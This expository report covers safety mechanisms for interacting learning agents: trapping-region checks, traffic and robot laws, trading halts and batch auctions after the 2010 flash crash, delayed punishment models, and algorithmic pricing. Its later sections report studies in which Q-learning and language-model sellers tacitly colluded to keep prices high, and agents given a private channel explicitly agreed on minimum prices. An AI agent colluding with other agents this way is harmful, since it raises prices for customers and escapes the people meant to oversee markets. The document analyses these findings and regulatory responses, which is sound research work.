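If the designer has formulas for the learning rule, a program can prove that a box is a trapping region. It tests the middle of each face. If $F$ points inwards strongly enough there, a known limit on how quickly $F$ can change from point to point guarantees that it points inwards across the whole face. Otherwise the program splits the face in two and tests each half. If the designer can only run simulations, the program tests a sample of points instead, which gives evidence but not proof.

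Czechowski and Oliehoek first tried the method on a toy version of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. Each learner here has a single number, $\psi$ or $\theta$, and tries to reduce its own loss:

$$L_1=\psi^4+b\psi\theta,\qquad L_2=\theta^4-b\psi\theta$$

The only equilibrium is at zero, but the learners move away from it and end up in a cycle. Suppose the designer wants both numbers to stay between $-a$ and $a$. At the edge, learning pushes a number inwards with a strength of at least $4a^3-ba$, which is positive if $a>\tfrac12\sqrt b$. For $a=0.1$, the program accepted $b=0.01$, $0.02$ and $0.03$ and rejected $0.05$. It also accepted $0.04$, but only for learning rates below $10^{-17}$. This is probably a rounding error, since the inward push at the corners is exactly zero when $b=0.04$.

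The toy example shows that the method works without convergence, but it is an easy test. The learners leave the equilibrium only because they move in steps, and with small steps the cycle is tiny. At $b=0.03$ and a learning rate of 0.001, its radius is about 0.0004.

The second experiment used a traffic simulator. Four junctions, each 200 metres from its nearest neighbours, learned how to divide a 60-second cycle between two directions of traffic. Each tried to reduce the waiting time on its own approach roads. The researchers wanted every direction to get at least 20 seconds of green, so they checked the region in which each junction gives the first direction between 20 and 40 seconds. They tested 125 points on each of the region's eight faces, and the learning updates pointed inwards at all of them. Learning paths that started on the boundary also stayed inside.

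Czechowski and Oliehoek conclude that learning can't leave this region. This conclusion is too strong, because they had no formula for the simulator's behaviour and couldn't rule out an unsafe point between the samples. However, the check took only half an hour on 32 processors, whereas 500 steps of learning took about eight hours on one.

The computation required grows exponentially with the number of strategies. With the same spacing, ten junctions would need about 39 million simulations instead of 1,000. The same computers would take more than two years to run them, even if each simulation took no longer than before.

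A city that controls all its junctions could set a minimum of 20 seconds for each direction. Trapping regions are more useful when the person responsible for safety doesn't control the agents. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could check companies' learning algorithms together before approving them.

### Surprises, disobedience and change

A useful law guarantees only the goals that its designer listed. In the corridor, a robot couldn't legally stop in cell 4 for a repair. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that the grid laws have a similar problem, because a robot that stops to assemble something may block others. They solve this by adding workstation areas, but only a designer who expects assembly work would include them.

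Minimal laws help because they forbid only the actions that have to be forbidden. Testing agents together, as the 2026 Singapore guidance recommends, may also reveal situations the designer missed.

Agents might also disobey. On the ring, a robot that illegally stops will be hit by the robot behind it if that robot moves clockwise, as the law allows. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys and leave open how much damage a rogue agent could do. Even a robot designed to obey may break a law when its sensors fail, which is a reason to prefer simple laws.

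Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, it may be irrational for some of them to follow the law. This depends on the payoffs. A driver gains nothing by keeping left when everyone else keeps right, so a law to keep right needs little enforcement. In the 1997 version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who obey a law to cooperate get 1 each, but a player who breaks it while the other obeys gets 3. Such a law needs an authority that can detect and punish defection.

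Laws can also become outdated. The main-road law assumes that there are few robots compared with the size of the grid, so a warehouse that keeps adding robots will eventually need another law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe a more flexible approach by Briggs and Cook, in which agents can try different laws, from strict to lenient, and agree on one while they plan. The agents can then relax a law that is stricter than they need, but someone still has to supply the alternatives.

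Learned conventions can become outdated too. Under the 1997 rule, an agent that keeps scoring 1 will never switch to a better action that it hasn't tried, because that action's total is zero. An agent with a long memory is also slow to react when the convention starts to fail. Suppose it has scored 1 in each of its last 200 meetings and now scores −1 every time. If it remembers everything, it needs 201 bad meetings before its total falls below zero. If it remembers only its last 20 meetings, it needs 11.

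Pausing the agents or returning them to earlier strategies, as Hammond and colleagues propose, could limit the damage in the meantime. But if the earlier strategies no longer work because conditions have changed, the designer will have to find a new law.

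## Stock exchanges, with pauses, batched trading and rules that react late

Stock exchanges have halted trading during steep price falls for decades, and their experience offers mixed evidence on the kind of pause Hammond and colleagues propose for AI agents. A pause can give buyers time to return, but traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. Exchanges can also slow trading at all times by matching orders in batches, which removes most of the advantage of trading faster.

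### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to the market for E-mini futures. These are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

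At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, who use programs to trade within fractions of a second and try never to hold much, were among the first buyers. Other firms bought futures and sold shares at the same time, which carried the fall into the stock market. After buying a few thousand contracts, the high-frequency traders started selling, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

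This created a feedback loop. The selling program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, but much of that volume now came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. For every extra 1,000 contracts traded in a minute, the program could sell about 90 more in the next. By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

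At that moment the exchange's Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard, paused trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. It pauses trading when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't match any. Trading then resumes with an auction at a single price.

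According to the exchange's owner, CME Group, trading resumed at 1056.75, slightly above the last price, and reached 1097 within three minutes. The selling program kept running until about 2:51 and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts while prices rose. Since the seller was still active, the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return, as CME Group (2010) also argues. The company has an interest in defending its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, but the timing supports this explanation. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

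The pause covered only futures. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after futures had begun to recover, because there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny, because the only bids left were placeholders that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08, most prices had returned to normal.

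People disagree about how much blame the seller deserves. Waddell & Reed, the fund company the press identified as the seller, argued in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. Kirilenko and colleagues found that it couldn't that day partly because the 16 most active high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 on sale.

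Those accounts didn't behave unusually, either. The relationship between their holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell further. Their usual trading did little harm on an ordinary day, but it added to the pressure when buyers were scarce. Hammond and colleagues likewise report that later studies don't regard high-frequency trading as the cause of the crash, although it contributed.

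Many of the programs involved did not learn. The selling program followed its 9% rule throughout, and the steady behaviour of the high-frequency accounts suggests that they too were following fixed rules. The crash is therefore evidence about fast agents reacting to one another, but provides little evidence about learning dynamics. It also does not show that a pause would work as well on agents that learn from pauses. After several halts, a learning agent might start selling as soon as another halt seemed likely.

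### Price bands and market-wide halts

US regulators responded with limits on individual shares. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of five-minute pauses for any stock whose price moved sharply within five minutes, according to its bulletin for investors. In May 2012 it approved a more refined system, "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a moving price band. For large companies, the band usually extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, shares can trade only between $38 and $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

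Market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, stop all share trading at once. Under rules the SEC revised in 2012, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Unlike the pause in 2010, a market-wide halt leaves sellers no other US stock exchange to move to.

A price limit lets trading continue within a permitted range, so unfilled sell orders pile up at the bottom of that range. A halt temporarily stops all trading. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) compares the two in a simulated market where some traders sell automatically to limit their losses. The two rules were about equally good at preventing price falls when they used the same price range and time period. But the simulation didn't include traders anticipating the rules, which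 is the behaviour that critics of halts worry about most.

The halts of March 2020 are encouraging. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, triggering a halt each time, but it did not fall 13% on any of those days, which would have triggered a second. It might not have fallen that far even without a halt, but there was no sign that a first halt made a second inevitable.

On 24 August 2015, halts seem to have done more harm. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the stock market opened, SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen more than 5% below its previous close. E-mini futures had fallen 5%, the most their price limit allowed, so traders who wanted to protect themselves by selling futures could no longer do so at a realistic price.

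Trading in many other funds then stopped and restarted repeatedly. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts that day, with 327 exchange-traded products affected. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of investments that people can buy and sell like a share. Dealers normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely if a halt may stop them after only one of the two trades.

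According to The Trade, the SEC's study concluded that trading rules and opening procedures made the volatility worse. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that a surge in trading volume, together with a fall in the number of people willing to trade, set off the pauses. Trading was more likely to pause in funds that moved closely with the S&P 500. The pauses therefore began as a response to real disorder, even if they later added to it.

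### Selling before the halt

The circuit breaker China introduced in January 2016 looks like a clearer failure. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies, and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds in the first half-hour, and shares traded for only about 15 minutes all day. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

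One explanation is the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt pushes prices towards the level that triggers it. An investor who may need cash this afternoon has a reason to sell now if the market could close in ten minutes. When many investors do this, their selling causes the fall that closes the market. China's thresholds made this more likely because they were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would close the market until the next day.

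In the mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a circuit breaker lowers share prices and makes them more volatile, which raises the chance of a trading halt. The chance of a halt rises further as prices approach the threshold that triggers it.

The empirical evidence is less clear. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examined Taiwanese shares, which had daily limits on rises and falls. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence of a similar effect at the lower limit was weak, which fits poorly with the theory that a limit on falls causes panic selling. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) studied the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. The pauses tended to interrupt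 price trends and helped prices reflect information, but trading afterwards was more volatile and more expensive.

Even in the Chinese case, the decline as a whole can be explained without the circuit breaker. Investors were already worried about the economy and the currency, and shares kept falling that month after the breaker was removed. But the speed of the second fall on each day is hard to explain without it.

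A designer of pauses for other agents would face the same problem. Agents can plan for a predictable threshold, and those that learn can work it out from experience even if nobody tells them. A wide gap between the first halt and the final closure should reduce the incentive to rush, and so should reopening soon enough that being trapped does little harm.

### Trading in batches

Pauses interrupt trading only in emergencies. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a limit that applies all day, called a frequent batch auction. Exchanges would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them together at a single price.

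Most exchanges instead trade continuously, handling orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers to sell shares in an S&P 500 fund for $100, and E-mini futures suddenly rise. Everyone can see that the fund is now worth $100.10. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while other traders try to buy at the old price, a practice called sniping. If ten equally fast firms react, including the dealer, the dealer cancels in time in one case out of ten.

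Dealers make up for these losses by charging ordinary investors more. Suppose news moves the fair price by 10 cents, up or down, and four investors trade between moves. With many fast rivals, dealers have to quote about 2 cents away from the fair price. They earn 8 cents from the four investors and lose 8 cents to a sniper, who gains the 10-cent move minus the dealer's 2 cents.

Making every trader faster doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still arrives first. Each firm has to keep up anyway, so it spends money on faster cables and computers that don't benefit investors. In the model, competition drives firms to spend as much on speed as they could win from it.

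Budish and colleagues supported the argument with data on E-mini futures and SPY from 2005 to 2011. The two prices moved almost identically over an hour, but over ten milliseconds in 2011 their correlation was only about 0.1. Fast traders could profit when the prices were briefly out of line. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one barely changed. Budish and colleagues estimated that these opportunities were worth about $75 million a year in this pair of products alone. Kirilenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in the days before the flash crash. When high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in a given second, prices usually rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds.

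A batch auction weakens the race in two ways. First, arriving earlier in the interval brings no advantage. If a fast trader reacts 0.1 milliseconds sooner than a slow dealer and the interval is 100 milliseconds, the difference matters only for news in the last 0.1 milliseconds, or 0.1% of the time. Second, snipers have to compete on price. If several bid for the dealer's outdated offer in the same batch, they drive the price up towards $100.10, so the dealer loses little or nothing.

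Batching makes it harder to offset a trade on one exchange with a trade on another, because traders learn only at the end of each interval whether they have bought or sold. If only one exchange adopts batching, the race for speed continues on the others. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges have little reason to adopt a design that makes speed worthless, because they profit from selling fast data and connections.

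Later research confirmed that the race is large. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. Shares in the 100 largest companies each had about one race per minute. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. The researchers estimated that eliminating these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

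That figure is a projection, because London kept continuous trading. Aldrich and López Vargas (2020) tested batching directly in *Experiments in high-frequency trading*, with people trading in laboratory markets. In batch auctions, traders sniped less, spent less on speed and faced lower trading costs than in continuous trading, and sudden shocks disturbed the market less. Real exchanges have not followed, and Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders every five seconds, moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

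Batching might not have prevented the flash crash. The E-mini market reopened after the five-second pause with a batch auction, which went well. But a program that sells 75,000 contracts regardless of price can still push prices down in one auction after another if too few people want to buy.

### Punishment that arrives late

Trading halts and batch auctions act within seconds, but regulators usually punish misconduct much later, when agents may already have changed their behavior. In the preprint *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, independent researcher Itkin (2026) asks whether this delay alone can make a stable group unstable.

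In the model, each agent either conforms or behaves "radically", which pays more but risks punishment. The share of radical agents, $x$, follows the replicator dynamics with a delayed penalty:

$$\dot x(t)=x(t)\,[1-x(t)]\,\big[a-C\,p(x(t-\Delta))\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $a$ is the extra payoff from radical behaviour before any punishment.
- $C$ is the cost of being punished.
- $\Delta$ is the delay, so the authority responds to the share of radical agents $\Delta$ units of time ago.
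- $p$ is the probability of punishment, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the observed share increases.
- $k$ is the steepness of that curve. With a high $k$, the authority switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment.

The group is at rest when the average punishment cancels the extra payoff, so that $Cp(x^*)=a$. Here $x^*$ is the share of radical agents at the rest point. Without delay, the group returns to it after a small disturbance. With delay, a small deviation $u$ changes at the rate

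$$\dot u(t)=-b\,u(t-\Delta),\qquad b=k\,a\,x^*(1-x^*)\left(1-\frac aC\right)$$

The number $b$ measures how strongly the group is pushed back towards its rest point. As with the learning rate and the number of drivers in the two-road game, what matters is a product. The group is stable only if $b\Delta$ is below $\pi/2$, which gives a critical delay of

$$\Delta_c=\frac{\pi}{2k\,a\,x^*(1-x^*)\left(1-\frac aC\right)}$$

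With $k=10$, $a=0.5$, $C=1$ and $x^*=0.3$, $b=0.525$ and the critical delay is about 3.0 units of time. At this delay, the share of radical agents rises and falls in a cycle lasting 12 units, so the authority is a quarter of a cycle behind. When the share has fallen back to its normal level, the authority is still responding to its peak, so punishment is at its harshest and drives the share too low. When the share reaches its lowest point, the authority is only beginning to relax, and the share later rises too high again.

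Doubling $k$ to 20 halves the critical delay to 1.5, so a more decisive authority has to react faster. Doubling the punishment $C$ lowers the critical delay less, to about 2.7, if the authority otherwise responds as before. It also reduces the equilibrium share of radical agents from 30% to 19%.

Itkin's claim that the critical delay also shrinks as radical behaviour becomes more rewarding is true only up to a point. With $C=1$ and the same response curve as in the first example, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the critical delay to about 4.0. The authority then punishes radical behaviour 80% of the time at the rest point, so it has little room to punish more when the share rises.

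Itkin proves that just beyond the critical delay, the swings start small and grow gradually as the delay increases. Play is then unstable from day to day but stays within a limited range. Delay doesn't destabilize every model. The paper cites work by Iijima on a class of learning dynamics whose stability doesn't depend on the delay.

### Which agents cope with delay

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network of six communities. Each chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour at every step. More radical behaviour earned more, and the probability of punishment depended on the group's average behaviour $\Delta$ steps earlier. In some groups, agents chose with fixed probabilities and ignored the authority. In others, every agent reacted at once to the latest signal of how strict the authority was. In the rest, agents used Q-learning, so their value estimates reflected past punishments.

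Each combination of agent type and delay had 50 runs of 500 steps. Itkin counted a run as a "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were radical at any point in its second half. The word is slightly misleading, because the average share of radical agents over that half never exceeded 30% in these runs.

| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy agents | Agents reacting at once | Q-learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
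| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

With no delay, the agents that reacted at once were perfectly stable. At a delay of two steps, 90% of their runs were still stable, but at three steps 62% ran away. These agents became more radical whenever the signal was low, although it was low only because the authority hadn't yet seen what they were doing. The resemblance to the critical delay of 3.0 in the earlier example is a coincidence, because steps in the simulation don't correspond to units of time in the formula.

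Itkin concludes that reacting to outdated signals causes the instability, and that learning partly protects against it. The results support the first claim better than the second. Q-learning agents resisted long delays better, but with no delay only about 42% of their runs were stable, compared with 100% for the reactive agents, which have no memory. Which type is safer therefore depends on the delay. The experiment also tested only one reactive rule, so it's unclear how much of its poor performance comes from the lack of memory and how much from the rule's details. The Q-learning results changed little when Itkin varied the learning rate between 0.05 and 0.2.

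Fixed-policy agents don't respond to the authority, so its delay can't disrupt them, but punishment can't improve their behaviour either.

The percentages also depend on what share of agents must be radical to count as a runaway. At a delay of 20, the figure for agents that reacted at once is 100% with a threshold of 30%, and 64% with a threshold of 50%. The three types ranked in the same order at these thresholds and on a more densely linked network.

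When an authority can't respond sooner, responding more gradually can reduce runaways. At a delay of 15 steps, lowering $k$ from 40 to 3 cut the share of runs in which Q-learning agents ran away from 64% to 16%. Itkin also tried replacing the fixed authority with one that learned how severely to punish. At a delay of six steps, runaways fell from 32% to 20%, but milder swings became more common, and with 50 runs the improvement could be due to chance. The learning authority received the same delayed information as the fixed one, so it could only adjust its response to a situation that had already passed.

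Another approach is to make agents respond differently from one another to old information. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, by Youssefmir and Huberman, models agents choosing between two shared resources, such as two computers. Agents acting on outdated reports of how busy each resource was could swing back and forth between the two, sometimes chaotically. When agents could choose among 100 strategies that used information of different ages, and successful strategies spread through the group, the agents stopped moving in unison and the group settled without any authority punishing them.

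In simulations with 5,000 agents, the group kept drifting from one mix of strategies to another because many mixes were equally stable. Occasionally it drifted into an unstable mix, which caused a burst of large swings before the group settled again. When agents switched strategies more often, these bursts ended sooner but happened more often.

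## Pricing agents, and the case where the stable outcome is collusion

Regulators of stock exchanges worry about prices that move too much, but when shops use software to set prices, stable prices can also cause harm. Prices can settle close to what a monopolist would charge and return to that level after every disturbance.

### How a threat keeps prices high

In a Bertrand game, sellers compete by setting prices. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them $10 per unit. Every day, 100 customers buy one unit each from the cheaper shop, as long as it charges no more than $20. If the shops charge the same price, they split the customers equally.

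If both charge $20, each earns $500 a day. But a shop that cuts its price to $19.99 gets all the customers and earns $999. Its rival then has a reason to charge $19.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is within a cent or two of cost. Both shops charging that price is a Nash equilibrium of the game played once.

Shops that meet every day can keep the price at $20 with a threat. If either undercuts, both charge $10 for the next two days and then return to $20. Let $\delta$ be the value a shop places on a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today, and suppose it is 0.95. Over three days, a shop that keeps to $20 earns

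$$500\,(1+\delta+\delta^2)\approx\$1{,}426$$

while a shop that cheats earns $999 on the first day and nothing on the other two. The threat is credible because, while one shop charges $10, the other can't earn anything at any price.

If the punishment lasts forever, the shops can sustain $20 whenever $\delta$ is at least about a half. With $n$ shops, each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by cheating, so $\delta$ must be at least about $1-1/n$. The shops can do this without exchanging a message, as long as they see past prices and care enough about future profits. Economists call this tacit collusion.

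### Q-learning sellers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether Q-learning programs would discover such threats by themselves. In the main simulation, two sellers repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Their products differed slightly, so a seller could charge a little more than its rival without losing every customer. A product that cost 1 to supply would therefore sell for about 1.47 even under competition, compared with about 1.92 if a monopolist owned both sellers.

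Each program remembered both prices from the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations. For every situation $s$ and price $a$, it kept an estimate $Q(s,a)$. The usual Q-learning update gained a term for the value of the next situation, $s'$, on top of the profit just earned, $\pi$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The term with $\delta$ lets a program learn that a price cut can raise its profit now but lower it later. At first the programs chose prices at random, then did so less and less often. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended each session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

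They measured collusion by

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a seller's average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ its profit under competition and $\pi^M$ its profit under monopoly. Competition gives 0 and full collusion gives 1. Depending on the learning rate and the amount of exploration, $\Delta$ ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it was 85%. For every 100 potential customers, each seller earned about 32, compared with 22 under competition and 34 under monopoly.

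High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. A threat to punish undercutting works only if the programs can remember past prices and give enough weight to future profits, so the researchers tested for collusion by weakening each condition. When the programs couldn't remember past prices, profits fell almost to the competitive level. When the weight on future profits was much lower, at $\delta=0.35$, $\Delta$ fell to 16%.

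The researchers then waited until prices had settled and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded with a cut of its own, and both prices climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven rounds. From a price of 1.78, for example, the rival cut by about 13%, whatever the size of the original cut. Cheating lowered the total discounted profit of the program that did it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues point out that this further drop makes sense as a punishment, but not if prices were simply drifting back to their resting level.

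This collusion was also robust. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from every possible pair of starting prices. In about a third of sessions, prices settled into a short repeating cycle instead of staying constant, but profits were nearly as high. With three sellers $\Delta$ was still 64%, and with four it was 56%.

The main objection is that learning took far too long. At typical settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years if a shop changed its prices every five minutes. Costs, products and competitors would all change in that time. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. But training in advance only partly answers the objection. When they paired trained programs with new partners, $\Delta$ fell from 85% to about 20%, so most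 of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. Profits then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the original level.

### Language-model sellers

A language model is already trained, so it can start setting prices at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pairs of agents based on GPT-4 in almost the same market. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program. The agents couldn't send each other messages.

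Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, which is less than a year of daily price changes. How far they rose depended on a few words in the instructions. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, while another mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions, run 21 times each, led to high prices, but under the first, combined profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second version didn't lower prices by giving agents new information.

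Judging by their notes, the agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also answered a rival's price cuts with their own cuts, which faded over several rounds, much as the Q-learning programs did.

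Some pairs charged even more than a monopolist would, which lowered both sellers' profits, so the agents had not simply found the most profitable prices. But agents that try to avoid price wars can keep prices high even if they misjudge the best price. GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in a 2026 revision that the results also hold for the much more capable GPT-5.2. Agents can also collude by dividing up customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models with persistent memory divided several product markets among themselves without communicating directly.

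Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents, all paying the same wholesale price of 10, each tried to maximise their own profit. When they could talk over a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who served which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

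When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence, because identical sellers also charge the same price when competition has driven it down to cost. How far the matched prices were above 10 matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report that or how many times it ran the experiment. Collusion is still the likelier explanation, because the agents studied by Fish and colleagues kept prices high with no private channel.

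### Which outcomes learners can reach

Simulations show only what happened in the markets the researchers chose. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about which payoffs are possible. It builds on the folk theorem, a classic result that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to.

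In the example with two shops, each can keep the other's profit at zero by charging $10. The shops could therefore divide any total up to $1,000 a day, as long as both earn something. They could earn $500 each, $800 and $200, or a few dollars each, which is close to what they would earn under competition.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that independent learners can reach these outcomes even if they remember only a limited number of past rounds. For each target outcome, they construct strategies that follow a usual pattern of play and punish departures from it, so that any player who changes its own strategy does strictly worse. Q-learning agents are very likely to keep to these strategies if they learn slowly enough and start with estimates close enough to those that support the strategies. The same holds for a family of other learning rules that includes a version of the replicator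 dynamics.

The theorem describes what happens near each outcome, but not how near the agents must start or how likely they are to get there from a random start. Its main version also assumes that agents observe one another's actions perfectly. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that collusion is an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning, but the proof does not support this, because it applies equally to outcomes where sellers earn almost nothing. The proof does show that a regulator could not tell whether customers were paying too much from the fact that prices had settled.

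### Limits on what sellers can see and say

Closing private channels would prevent explicit agreements like those in Anthropic's experiment, and make any attempt to get around the ban easier to recognise as deliberate. In other settings, though, the same channels help agents cooperate in ways people want. A ban also would not have affected the Q-learning programs or the GPT-4 agents, which had no private channel. They could see each other's prices, which was enough to notice a cut and respond to it.

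A stronger limit would hide those prices from competitors. Calvano and colleagues' programs without memory priced almost competitively, which suggests that hiding prices could work if sellers had nothing to react to. But customers need to see prices to find the cheapest seller, and any competitor can pose as a customer. A seller can also suspect a competitor's price cut when its own sales fall. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that some of their results still hold when agents see only a shared signal of what the others did, so partial secrecy may not be enough.

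Regulators could also limit what firms tell their agents, but an inspector would find little to object to in the instructions used in the GPT-4 experiment. The version that mentioned selling more at lower prices reduced prices, but they stayed above the competitive level.

Collusion weakens more when the set of sellers changes. When one firm entered and left Calvano and colleagues' market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 rounds, $\Delta$ fell below 60% and punishments became mild enough that cheating was often profitable. This was the most disruptive change tested, though prices were still far from competitive. Making it easy for new sellers to join a marketplace would probably weaken collusion for the same reason, and it would give customers more choice.

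### Limits on how often prices change

Fast repricing helps sellers collude because a seller that undercuts the others has less time to profit before they respond. In theory, an agent that can reprice almost instantly is in the same position as an extremely patient one. A rule that froze each price for a day or a week would let a seller that cut its price keep the extra customers for longer.

In the example with two shops, however, the freeze would have to be impractically long. Suppose the shops value profit a year from now 10% less than profit today, and both set new prices on the same dates. The threat of permanent punishment fails only if $\delta$, measured from one price change to the next, is below about a half, which requires a freeze of more than six years. With ten shops the threshold is 0.9, which still requires a freeze of about a year. Sellers who expect the market to change soon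 care less about distant profits, so a shorter freeze might stop them from colluding, but a delay of a few hours would make very little difference.

Freezes can help sellers coordinate. Calvano and colleagues cite theoretical work by Maskin and Tirole, and experiments by Leufkens and Peeters, which suggest that committing to a price for a short time makes coordination easier. In those models the sellers take turns, so each sees the other's committed price before responding. Taking turns may keep prices high among sellers in the same way that it steadied the drivers who were choosing between two roads. A freeze also stops honest sellers from quickly passing on lower costs or clearing unsold stock.

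### Marketplace rules that reward price cuts

An online marketplace decides which products its customers see, so it can reward sellers for cutting prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020), a working paper, studies two rules for doing this, in theory and with Q-learning sellers. The simpler rule shows customers only a fixed number of the cheapest products.

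If the sellers compete, showing only some of the products drives prices down to cost but gives customers less choice. Customers gain overall if the marketplace shows more than about 37% of the products. If the sellers collude and are patient enough to keep doing so, customers lose however many products the marketplace shows, because prices fall somewhat but not enough to make up for the lost variety. The colluding sellers can all charge the same price and take turns being visible, so none has to leave the cartel to find customers.

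In the simulations, the simple rule lowered prices but didn't always benefit customers. Their gains were sometimes above 35%, but in other cases, especially when the sellers cared a lot about future profits, the loss of variety outweighed the lower prices.

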